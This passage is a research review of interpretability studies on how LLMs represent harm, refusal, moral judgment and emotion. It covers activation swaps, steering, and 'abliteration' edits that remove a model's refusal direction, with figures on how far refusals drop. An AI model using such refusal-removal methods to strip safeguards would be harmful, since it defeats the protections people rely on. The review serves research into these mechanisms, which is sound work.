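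Steering models along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now represented them as harmful. The answer generally stayed "No" when they steered along the refusal direction.

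But "No" is also a word that models use to refuse, so the second result could mean either that the model still considered the request harmless or that it was trying to decline. A reader raised a similar problem under Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post of the same name. They replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words associated with refusal. Sun and colleagues give a similar word-based explanation for arousal steering.

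The evidence that the harm direction changes a model's judgment also varies by model. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none when Reblitz-Richardson matched the size of the steering to that of a random control. The separation between the two directions seems more general. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the directions differed most in the late layers.

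An emotion could therefore make a request seem more harmful, or it could make the model more likely to refuse regardless of how harmful the request seems. Under strongly lowered arousal, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, which looks more like the second effect.

### Swapping activity between matched requests

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tested which information a model's decision to refuse depends on. The experiment compared moral content with harm and did not target emotion, but its method could also be applied to emotion.

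Reblitz-Richardson found directions for moral content using three collections of text: short stories about everyday moral choices, fables, and first-person statements about right and wrong. Each moral text had a neutral counterpart. In one illustrative pair, the moral text describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, while the neutral text describes her counting her change before leaving the shop. Subtracting the neutral average from the moral average gave one direction per collection. The three directions span the moral subspace.

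The harm direction came from pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. The refusal direction came from requests the model refused and requests it answered. A fourth direction separated cases where the model was about to approve of an act from cases where it was about to disapprove. Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal and judgment directions at the same token, just before the reply, so that a single swap could show effects on both.

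While the model processes the honest request, researchers can replace some of its internal activity with activity recorded from the embezzlement request and see whether the refusal signal grows. Replacing everything that differs between the two requests should change the signal a lot. If replacing only the part of the difference that lies along moral directions has nearly the same effect, those directions carry most of the information the refusal decision uses.

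With h as the activity for the current request, g as the activity for its partner, and the columns of V as the moral directions, the partial swap is

h′ = h + VVᵀ(g − h)

This is similar to ablation, except that the moral component takes its partner's value instead of going to zero. The result is therefore closer to something the model would produce for a real request. The share of the full effect that k moral directions carry is

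R(k) = change after swapping k directions / change after swapping everything

In the first 23 pairs, swapping everything changed OLMo-3's refusal signal by 0.0833. Swapping only the three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by 0.0282, or 34% as much, while swapping three random directions changed it by only 0.0005. The moral subspace accounted for 52% of the effect on judgment.

### Harm and moral content in OLMo-3

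Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 pairs, for a total of 42, and swapped up to 16 directions along which moral texts differ from neutral ones.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of full effect on judgment | Share of full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. The harm direction alone produced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm, while moral judgment draws on a wider range of moral content.

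The difference between refusal and judgment is less certain than it appears in the table. In a related comparison, Reblitz-Richardson measured the share of each effect produced by a restricted swap. The shares differed by 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether there is one.

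The evidence for a difference therefore depends on refusal levelling off. With 16 directions, the interval for refusal was 0.13 to 0.41, well below judgment's 0.66, but this comparison ignores the uncertainty in the 0.66. The judgment figures also come from pairs shared by the original run and the replication, so the replication's new pairs tested only refusal. In those new pairs alone, refusal levelled off at about 0.20, with an interval that reached zero.

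Even if the difference is real, harm explains only part of the refusal signal. About three quarters of the effect came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction accounted for a third of the full effect. The rest could involve the request's topic, wording or emotional tone, or the user's apparent intention, but the experiment wasn't designed to identify it.

These figures also measure an internal refusal signal, which a swap can change without changing the reply a user sees. In a separate test, in which similar requests became progressively more harmful, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones.

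### Other models use different information

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals seem to depend on much more moral content than harm alone. Swapping moral directions at layer 12 produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Swapping only the harm direction produced 0.59 of the effect on refusal.

Part of the contrast with OLMo-3 comes from the layer at which Reblitz-Richardson made the swap. The table above shows layer 16. At layer 12, the gap between OLMo-3's figures was much smaller, with 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment. Llama's refusal figure of 0.85 is still about twice OLMo-3's, so the models appear to differ.

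Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 because Llama's decision to refuse seems to form before layer 16. At layer 16, adding harmful content to a borderline request strengthened the refusal signal. Removing harmful content weakened the signal at earlier layers but had no reliable effect at layer 16. An experiment that removed fear representations from Llama only at a late layer might therefore find no change in refusals, even if fear had influenced the decision at an earlier layer.

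Qwen2.5-7B falls between the two. Moral directions produced 0.54 of the full effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone. Their effect on judgment was 0.12 larger, but the interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not determine whether Qwen's refusals depend less on moral content than its judgments do.

The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational, because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swapping experiment on this model. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content left after removing harm. At the end of the request, the similarity with harm was 0.977, but this figure means little because the texts used to build the two directions overlapped so much there.

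GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning affected whether it refused requests. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that described harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. Reasoning that excused harmful requests made it answer six of ten that it would otherwise refuse, and five of ten in a repeat. These samples are small, but they suggest that an emotion could influence refusal in a reasoning model through its written reasoning.

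The four models differ in size, architecture and training, so it isn't clear why they use different information. Training after the initial text-prediction stage is one plausible reason, since Meta's Llama and Tulu 3 start from the same weights but behaved differently in Reblitz-Richardson's pressure scenarios. An emotion that matters for refusal in one model may not matter in another.

### What else changes when refusal is removed

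Removing the refusal direction is another way to test whether refusal and moral judgment depend on the same things. Reblitz-Richardson edited three models so that one layer could no longer write along that direction, then gave them 48 multiple-choice moral scenarios.

OLMo-3 stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario. In a related test, its accuracy rose to 0.79. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped refusing, and its accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.812, within the range that Reblitz-Richardson saw after comparable random edits.

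The edit lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, or seven fewer correct answers, while random edits of the same size left it at about 0.747. The edit only partly removed refusal, lowering Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 90% to 47.5%. At half strength, Llama gave four fewer correct answers than it did without the edit, but its refusal rate stayed at 90%.

This fits the swapping results, because deleting Llama's refusal direction should damage moral judgment if that direction carries broad moral content. Llama still contained moral information after the edit, since newly trained probes identified moral content with perfect accuracy, but it used that information less successfully.

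The effect also depends on how a direction is removed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction from the output of layer 16 alone, without editing the weights, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. Removing five random directions, one at a time, changed none of the decisions. Removing the refusal direction itself can therefore increase refusals, so an increase after removing a fear direction would not show that fear normally makes the model comply.

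In the same experiment, removing the judgment direction raised refusals from 62 to 74. This suggests some connection between judgment and refusal even in OLMo-3, although the judgment direction may just be close to something else that controls refusal.

Removing one kind of refusal can affect others. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in categories such as copyright, deception and sexual content, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing the subspace for one category often changed a model's preference for refusing in another by about as much as in the original category. These effects were often asymmetric, so removing the subspace for category A could affect category B much more than the reverse.

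Removing a category tended to have the largest effects when it overlapped with another category and was also close to the model's final choice between refusing and complying. Removing a fear subspace close to that choice could therefore change refusals even if the model didn't normally use fear to decide.

Removing the refusal direction can also affect tasks with nothing to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two original models with two "abliterated" ones, whose weights have been edited to remove that direction. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read analysts' notes and a debate about a company, and bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, and each model repeated every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused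 the task.

| Result after removing refusal | Gemma 4 (26B) | Qwen3 (30B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a price rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | from 3.68 to 2.73 | from 3.46 to 1.29 |

Both edited models became more optimistic, including in weeks when the market fell. When asked to criticise their own decisions, they used fewer words of doubt but more words such as "although". Confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. When Fafuła had the models make the same decision again, the edited models were no more likely than the originals to change their answer.

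More optimism and less doubt could reflect a shift towards pleasant emotion, but Fafuła didn't measure the models' valence. In Llama, the small part of the refusal direction that overlaps with emotion points towards unpleasant emotion, so removing it would push the model slightly towards pleasant emotion, but Fafuła tested different models. A simple improvement in mood also would not obviously explain why confidence moved in opposite directions.

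It's also unclear whether removing refusal specifically caused these changes, because Fafuła compared each edited model with its original but not with a version edited along a random direction. Both edited models came from one developer, whose procedure isn't fully public, and the experiment used a single role in Polish. The results show that an edit meant to remove refusal can change other decisions, but not that refusal normally depends on optimism or doubt.

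### Sentiment in Llama's moral directions

Llama's refusals depend on broad moral content, and some of that content could be emotional. Returning extra change is morally good and pleasant to read about, while cruelty is morally bad and unpleasant to read about. The moral directions may therefore carry information about pleasantness as well as right and wrong.

Reblitz-Richardson checked whether Llama's apparent use of moral content was really just a response to harm. The check took the moral directions that strengthened Llama's refusal signal when harmful content was added, gave more weight to those with larger effects, and measured what fraction of this weighted set lay inside subspaces built from other contrasts.

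| Contrast used to build the subspace | Two directions | Four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of increasing harm | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Sentiment captured about as much of the relevant moral content as harm did, while random subspaces captured less than 0.002 of it. Moral directions built from a separate half of the moral texts captured about 0.76, so neither harm nor sentiment came close to accounting for all of that content.

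Sentiment may still matter less than harm for Llama's refusals. Descriptions of harm are usually unpleasant, so the two subspaces may capture the same part of the moral content, and Llama could be using that part only because it indicates harm. Subspaces built from differences in grammar or formality also captured up to 0.14, so some of the overlap with sentiment may come from features that most texts share.

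More importantly, these figures measure overlap, not influence on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson did not swap the sentiment directions on their own. To test whether those directions affect Llama's refusals, researchers could take equally harmful requests that differ in emotional tone, swap only the sentiment component, and measure the change in refusals.

The modest overlap doesn't exclude a role for emotion either, because a direction can have a large effect despite a small overlap. In the same model, the harm direction captured only 3.6% of the relevant moral content, yet swapping it alone produced 59% of the full effect on refusal. Sentiment is also a crude measure of emotion, since fear, anger and pity can all count as negative. A subspace that separates positive from negative text could miss the difference between alarm at a request and concern for its victim, even if that difference affected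 whether Llama refused.

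## Moral verdicts when emotion is added, steered or removed

The simplest way to test whether emotion affects a model's moral verdicts is to add an emotion word to the case and change nothing else. Saim and Jiang did this with 4,678 everyday situations on which opinions differ, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer is buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, and the two versions of this one began with "Feeling joy" and "Feeling remorse". Neither version gave a reason for the feeling.

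Seven models rated the acceptability of every version separately, from 1 to 7.

| Model | Average change with a pleasant emotion | Average change with an unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

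Saim and Jiang conclude that pleasant emotions make acts more acceptable to models and unpleasant ones make them less so. Only four of the seven models showed both effects. Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B rated acts slightly more acceptable with an unpleasant emotion, and Gemini rated them slightly less acceptable with a pleasant one. The more capable models' ratings changed less, and those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini hardly changed on average.

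The second test used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary or a birthday, but not because his brother has died or because the speaker cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion. With unpleasant emotions, Llama-3.1-8B reversed its judgments in 20% of the groups, rating the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. This is the paper's headline figure and the highest rate of any model. The rate for GPT-5.1 and Gemini was 3% or 4%.

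The gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims also shrank in 18% to 58% of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. This is weak evidence about emotion's effect, because a random disturbance would shrink the gap about half the time.

The main comparison was with the original sentence rather than one that began with a neutral phrase such as "On a Tuesday", so some of the changes may come from the rewording. But rewording alone can't easily explain Qwen3-8B's results, because the two kinds of emotion moved its ratings in opposite directions even though "Feeling joy" and "Feeling remorse" change the sentence in the same way.

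### Emotion as evidence about the act

In another situation, a parent completely cuts off a teenage daughter's internet access. A parent who does this with sadness probably thinks it is necessary, while one who does it with relief may just want the arguments to stop. Even a judge with no feelings could reasonably rate the two parents differently, because the emotion is evidence about the motive.

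Alternatively, a pleasant word may raise the rating of whatever it appears beside, regardless of what the word implies about the person. Psychologists describe a similar effect in people, who sometimes use their current mood to judge how good something is.

Remorse substantially raised the ratings of acts and relief lowered them, the opposite of what a simple effect of pleasantness would produce. Saim and Jiang suggest that models treat remorse as a sign that the person recognises the wrong, and relief as a sign that the person expected trouble. Pride and joy also lowered some ratings, perhaps because enjoying a questionable act looks callous. These results favour the first explanation, at least for these emotions. Compassion raised ratings and anger lowered them, which fits either explanation.

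Saim and Jiang also report that people don't show the shifts they found in models, but the evidence for this is thin. Four people rated 100 of the situations, giving averages of 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a pleasant emotion and 4.07 with an unpleasant one. Most of the increase with an unpleasant emotion came from one person, whose ratings rose by 0.85. The other three people's ratings rose by an average of 0.04, and one of these three showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B. Each person also rated all three versions of a situation, so they could have noticed that only the emotion differed and tried to be consistent.

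An emotion unrelated to the act would be a better test, because it could not be evidence about the motive. In a bachelor's thesis, *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions in Value Conflict*, Onen (2026) had three models imagine themselves in an unrelated story that evoked one of six emotions. The models then considered a situation where a value, such as obedience, conflicted with something else. They rated how strongly they endorsed the value and picked the action that best fitted it.

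All six emotions, including joy and trust as well as fear and disgust, led to milder actions in Llama-3.3-70B. In Qwen2.5-7B, emotion mainly raised the stated endorsement of the value without changing the actions. Joy made endorsements and actions agree more often in Llama and less often in Qwen.

Joy and disgust had similar effects on Llama's choices, but they should have had opposite effects if mood influenced those choices. This suggests that the stories mattered more than the emotions in them. Onen's baseline had no story, so a neutral story, such as one about waiting for a bus, might have had the same effect. Onen also told the models to answer in the emotional state they had imagined, which encourages role play.

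### Vivid suffering can favour breaking a rule

In a moral dilemma, the emotion may be felt by the people affected rather than the person who acts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers added details that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, with phrases such as "terrified screams", or changed strangers into family members.

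Each kind of detail made nearly all the models more likely to choose the forbidden act, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. For the models, spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect, followed by vivid suffering. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). Each person saw only one version of a scenario, which avoids the problem with the four raters above, but the differences of two to four points between these effects may not be reliable in a survey this small.

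In the dual-process account of human judgment, emotion stops people from pushing the man off the footbridge. Here emotion favours breaking the rule, because the people screaming are the ones the act would save. Removing a model's representations of fear or distress might therefore make it *less* willing to harm one person for the sake of others, depending on whose suffering the dilemma describes. But the result does not require an emotional reaction, since screams are also evidence of how badly the hostages are suffering.

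Sauter and Schirmer also found that steering could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to added context. They built the steering direction to capture that sensitivity rather than an emotion.

### Framing before and after instruction tuning

A model can represent a story as sympathetic without this affecting its verdict. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B to find out when the representation begins to affect the verdict. One version had only been pretrained to predict text, while the other had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as an assistant.

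The study used 100 fictional events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each told in two versions, one sympathetic to the person who acted and one condemning them. It then asked the model whether the actions were justified, and measured the model's raw score for "Yes" as the next token minus its score for "No".

| Gemma-3-4B | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe at telling the two framings apart | 92% | 97% |
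| Change in "Yes" minus "No" from condemning to sympathetic | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Overlap between framing and answer directions at layer 25 (cosine) | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The tuned model's average score was about −12 for the condemning versions, a firm "No", and about 0.1 for the sympathetic ones, which is evenly balanced. The pretrained model's answers hardly changed between versions, although a simple probe could identify the version from the model's internal activity.

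The last row suggests how tuning made the connection. The study compared the direction that separates sympathetic from condemning versions with the direction that raises "Yes" over "No" in the model's output. The two were almost perpendicular in the pretrained model but overlapped in the tuned one, so sympathetic framing now pushed the model towards "Yes".

Part of this may be because pretrained models often continue a text without answering the question in it. The pretrained Gemma model may therefore not have been giving a verdict that framing could change. Instruction tuning may have taught it to give verdicts, as well as making those verdicts depend on framing. Comparing the pretrained model's answers about obviously good and obviously bad acts would help separate these effects.

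The study also provides one of the few tests of whether a representation is necessary for an effect on moral verdicts. Removing a four-dimensional framing subspace from the tuned model at layer 25 reduced the effect of framing by 99%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 5%. The framing subspace partly overlapped with the "Yes" and "No" direction, so removing it could have interfered with the answer directly. Removing only the part that didn't overlap still reduced the effect by 82%.

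However, the study seems to have built the subspace from the same 100 events it used to test the removal. Deleting the main differences between two versions of a story will naturally make a model treat them more alike. The result would be stronger if removing the same subspace had the same effect on new stories.

The framing subspace may not be an emotion subspace, because the sympathetic versions contain more than a warmer tone. In one, the narrator says that every nation has agreed to exterminate the narrator's people, which is a reason for what follows. The score still changed by 10.78 when emotional vocabulary was held constant across framings in ten dilemmas. At layer 25, the direction separating pleasant from unpleasant descriptions of food, music, places and weather had an overlap of only 0.02 with the answer direction, compared with 0.31 for moral framing.

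Both checks suggest that the tuned model uses something more specific than pleasantness. They don't rule out emotion, because pity for a character is very different from enjoying a meal, and the study did not test removing the pleasantness direction.

In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made Gemma *more* likely to condemn the act. Fifteen of these were first-person accounts by the wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal. This would not happen if a warm tone simply raised approval. The pattern looks more like the results for pride and relief, where the speaker's attitude may lead to a harsher verdict.

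The framing effect also appeared in nine other instruction-tuned models, though the study had no pretrained versions of these for comparison. Larger models were not steadier, and in the Qwen2.5 family the average change grew from 7.89 at 3 billion parameters to 17.75 at 32 billion. Raw scores are hard to compare between models, but this is a reason to doubt that size alone makes moral verdicts less sensitive to framing.

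### Steering moral concerns

Moral foundations theory divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each concern from short descriptions of wrongdoing. They then steered the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of seven models along these directions and gave them a standard questionnaire about the five concerns.

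Scores rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. This result somewhat overstates how reliably steering works, because Yu and colleagues chose each model's layer by how well it responded to steering.

Instruction tuning had opposite effects on how strongly different model families responded to being pushed along a moral direction. It made Llama-3.1-8B about three and a half times as responsive and Mistral-7B about 20 times as responsive, but it made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. The pretrained Qwen models therefore changed their answers readily, which is some evidence against the idea that moral information has no effect before instruction tuning. The Gemma and Qwen results are compatible if a strong push can change a pretrained model's answers but the ordinary differences between two stories do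 not. Differences between the models may also explain the results.

A higher care score means that a model agrees more with statements about the importance of care. It doesn't measure whether the model would approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. But care is the moral concern most likely to involve emotion. Yu and colleagues found that in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, some internal features close to the care direction respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Removing each group of features separately would show whether the model's answers about care depend more on recognising physical suffering or emotional distress.

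Steering can also change how a model reaches a verdict without changing the verdict. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a dilemma in which the unsteered model weighs the benefit of the harmful option before refusing it, but refuses immediately when a "moral vector" is added. An experiment that recorded only the final choice would not detect this difference.

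### Steering between rules and consequences

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to move models between utilitarian reasoning and deontological reasoning, which judges acts by duties and rules instead of their consequences. They blocked some of the signals reaching units associated with deontology to make a model more utilitarian, and did the same to units associated with utilitarianism to make it more deontological. They then gave the models 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

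| Probability of naming the utilitarian framework | No intervention | Pushed towards utilitarian | Pushed towards deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The push towards utilitarian reasoning had the opposite effect in Vicuna, which became 20 points less likely to name that framework, although Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response. The push towards deontology worked in all three models.

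These percentages measure whether the model continues "From a" with "utilitarian" or "deontological", not whether it approves of the act. Two people can name different frameworks and still agree on what to do. The method is also partly circular. Yuan and colleagues chose which units to block partly by how closely each matched the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism" in the model's output, so blocking them could make the word less likely without changing the reasoning. They report that human evaluation supported the method, which is some evidence against this explanation.

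One small exploratory experiment used questions closer to a moral verdict, such as whether it is permissible to humiliate someone publicly to stop them harming many innocent people. The experimenters steered two 70-billion-parameter Llama models using internal features linked to words such as "moral". Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1, and its answers about harming one person to benefit many changed less than its answers about treating everyone's welfare equally. When the experimenters reversed the questions to ask about letting many people come to harm to avoid harming one, Llama 3.3 approved of more harm and became easier to steer, so its apparent firmness depended partly on the wording. The features' labels also did not reliably predict the effects of steering, so the experiment can't show which moral concept was responsible.

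### Emotion steering and political answers

None of those experiments steered emotion itself. The closest result comes from *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models along emotion directions. The models then answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties by their policy views.

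In Mistral-7B, pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right. These shifts were too small or too scattered to change the overall ranking of the parties in any of the 84 steered conditions. The other two models could hardly show an effect, because Qwen-2.5-7B gave a fixed answer to 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a direction that separates deontological from consequentialist reasoning. Steering along it changed Mistral's answers to moral questions as intended, but not Gemma's. Emotion steering changed Mistral's political answers and steering along this direction did not, so emotion probably didn't affect those answers by shifting Mistral's reasoning toward rules or consequences. It may instead have changed what tone seemed natural for an answer, or how threatening the issues appeared.

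As with the arousal experiments on refusal, these results don't show whether Mistral's ordinary answers depend on emotion.

### Moral goodness, grammar and price

Removing a pleasantness direction might damage moral judgment for a reason that has little to do with emotion. People can call a deed, a sentence or a watch "good", and a model's representations of these kinds of goodness may overlap. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this overlap using sentences about moral and immoral acts. Some versions had grammatical errors, and others mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. The researchers asked models to rate morality, grammar and price separately.

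Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-hit villages 9.29. The model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the act, but only at about 0.3 with the object's actual price. Human ratings of grammar were almost unrelated to morality.

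Moral goodness affected Qwen's ratings of grammar and economic value, but grammar and price hardly affected its moral ratings, which matched human ones almost perfectly (0.97). In the large commercial models, moral goodness mostly did not affect grammar ratings, although in some smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano, it did affect ratings of economic value.

Cho and colleagues then found a morality direction by subtracting the average activity for 48 immoral acts from the average for 48 moral ones. Ordinary ablation along this direction did not have reliable effects, so they subtracted twice the amount present:

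h′ = h − 2(h·v)v

This "double ablation" reverses the moral component instead of removing it, so a value of 2.6 becomes −2.6. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

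The improvement in the price ratings is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with them. The evidence about moral judgment itself is weaker. If this direction had carried all the moral information Qwen used, reversing it should have turned agreement with people into disagreement, but most of the agreement remained, with a correlation of 0.68. Cho and colleagues changed one layer at a time, so the model could have gotten the information from earlier layers or from other directions.

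They suspect that models mix these kinds of goodness because training text uses "good" and other pleasant words for all of them. The shared part could then be close to valence, although they did not compare the two. If it is, removing valence would also remove some moral information, so a change in moral verdicts would not show that the model had relied on emotion. Researchers could check this by collecting grammar and price ratings in the same experiment. If those ratings changed along with the moral verdicts, the likely cause would be a general representation of good and bad.

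### Dilemmas for a removal test

No published experiment appears to have removed emotion directions from a model and then given it moral dilemmas. *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B* removes valence and arousal directions while the model writes, but the model was only continuing a neutral prompt.

As with people, it would take the four kinds of dilemma in the CNI model to tell whether an edited model gives less weight to moral norms or does more cost-benefit reasoning. Its answer to the footbridge dilemma alone could reflect either change.

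Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, gave all four kinds of dilemma to three unedited models.

| Model | Sensitivity to consequences (C) | Sensitivity to norms (N) | Preference for inaction (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Norms influenced all three models, while consequences had almost no effect. Suppose removing a fear subspace from Llama3-8B raised its approval of footbridge-like sacrifices from 12% to 19%. Three changes could produce that rise. The table below gives the probability of acting that the CNI formulas predict for each change, starting from Llama's estimated values.

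| Llama3-8B | Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | Required, benefits exceed costs | Required, costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 12% | 7% | 70% | 65% |
| Weaker norms (N = 0.20) | 19% | 14% | 38% | 33% |
| More weight on consequences (C = 0.13) | 19% | 6% | 72% | 59% |
| Weaker preference for inaction (I = 0.63) | 19% | 14% | 77% | 72% |

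The first column, which represents the footbridge case, is the same for all three changes. They differ most clearly in the dilemmas where a norm requires action. If removing fear weakened Llama's norms, as higher alexithymia seems to do slightly in people, the model would become much less willing to take the required action. If removing fear led to more cost-benefit reasoning, the model would become slightly more willing to act when the benefits were larger and slightly less willing when the costs were larger.

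If removing emotion abolished Qwen-1.5-14B's sensitivity to norms (N), a test with only footbridge-like dilemmas could miss it. The model never accepted a forbidden act, whatever the benefits. With C at 0 and I at 1, the formulas predict that it would still accept none if N fell to zero, because its preference for inaction would stop it. The change would appear only when a norm requires action, and the model's acceptance rate in those dilemmas would fall from about half to zero.

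A real test would also need many more dilemmas. Wu and Deng used 12 of each kind and repeated each one ten times, with the randomness in the models' answers turned off. Almost all the acceptance rates are exact multiples of one twelfth, which suggests the repeats nearly always gave the same answer and added little information. A rise from 12% to 19% would be less than one extra dilemma out of 12.

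Models may show low sensitivity to consequences partly because they have difficulty comparing them. In *CORDA*, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when instructed to follow simple rules, such as avoiding direct personal harm, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when they had to minimise the proportion of people harmed. If an edit made a model worse at such comparisons, C could fall even though the model gave no less weight to saving lives. Researchers could detect this by including some questions solely about which option harms fewer people.

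PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models whose advice depended on whether a question was framed for a "yes" or a "no", a bias that people did not show. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people do. In Wu and Deng's dilemmas, "yes" meant accepting the act, so a habit of answering "no" would look like a preference for inaction. An edit that made "no" less likely could then be mistaken for a change in moral judgment. Researchers could avoid this by wording half of the questions so that "yes" means leaving things as they are.

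## Care for users when empathy directions are changed

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves. People use "empathy" for several things the model might do next. It may recognise that the user is in despair. It may express warmth, for example by saying how painful this sounds. It may also act to protect them by asking whether they are in immediate danger and explaining how to reach a crisis line.

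A model can recognise a user's distress, comfort them or give them practical help without doing the other two. The chatbots that Aquilina and colleagues tested recognised the distress of delusional users but often failed to direct them to help. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a model comforted an emotional user but did not answer their harmless request. Changing an empathy direction could likewise make a model sound colder but still give a crisis line, or sound warmer but omit it.

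Users seem to want both warmth and protection. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six replies to the message above, and their favourite acknowledged the user first and then showed standard crisis resources. On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked replies that kept the conversation going 1.30 places lower than replies that gave resources or handed the user over. Among people with two or more signs of risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. The people who most need crisis phone numbers may therefore find a bare list of them less appealing than other users do.

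Models register a user's suffering internally. *The Pain Axis* measured activity along emotion directions in 25 models just before they replied. When users described their own suffering, activity along the fear direction was 0.38 standard deviations above the average for all the study's scenarios, compared with 0.74 below it in neutral conversations. The sadness direction showed a similar but smaller difference. These measurements are evidence only that the models recognize suffering. To find out whether such directions affect what a model does for the user, researchers have to change them.

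### Detecting and steering "empathy in action"

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) came closest to testing how empathy directions affect helpful action. Cadile defines empathy in action as a willingness to set aside an assigned task to meet someone's need. In one of the study's game scenarios, the model is supposed to collect coins but sees someone being harassed.

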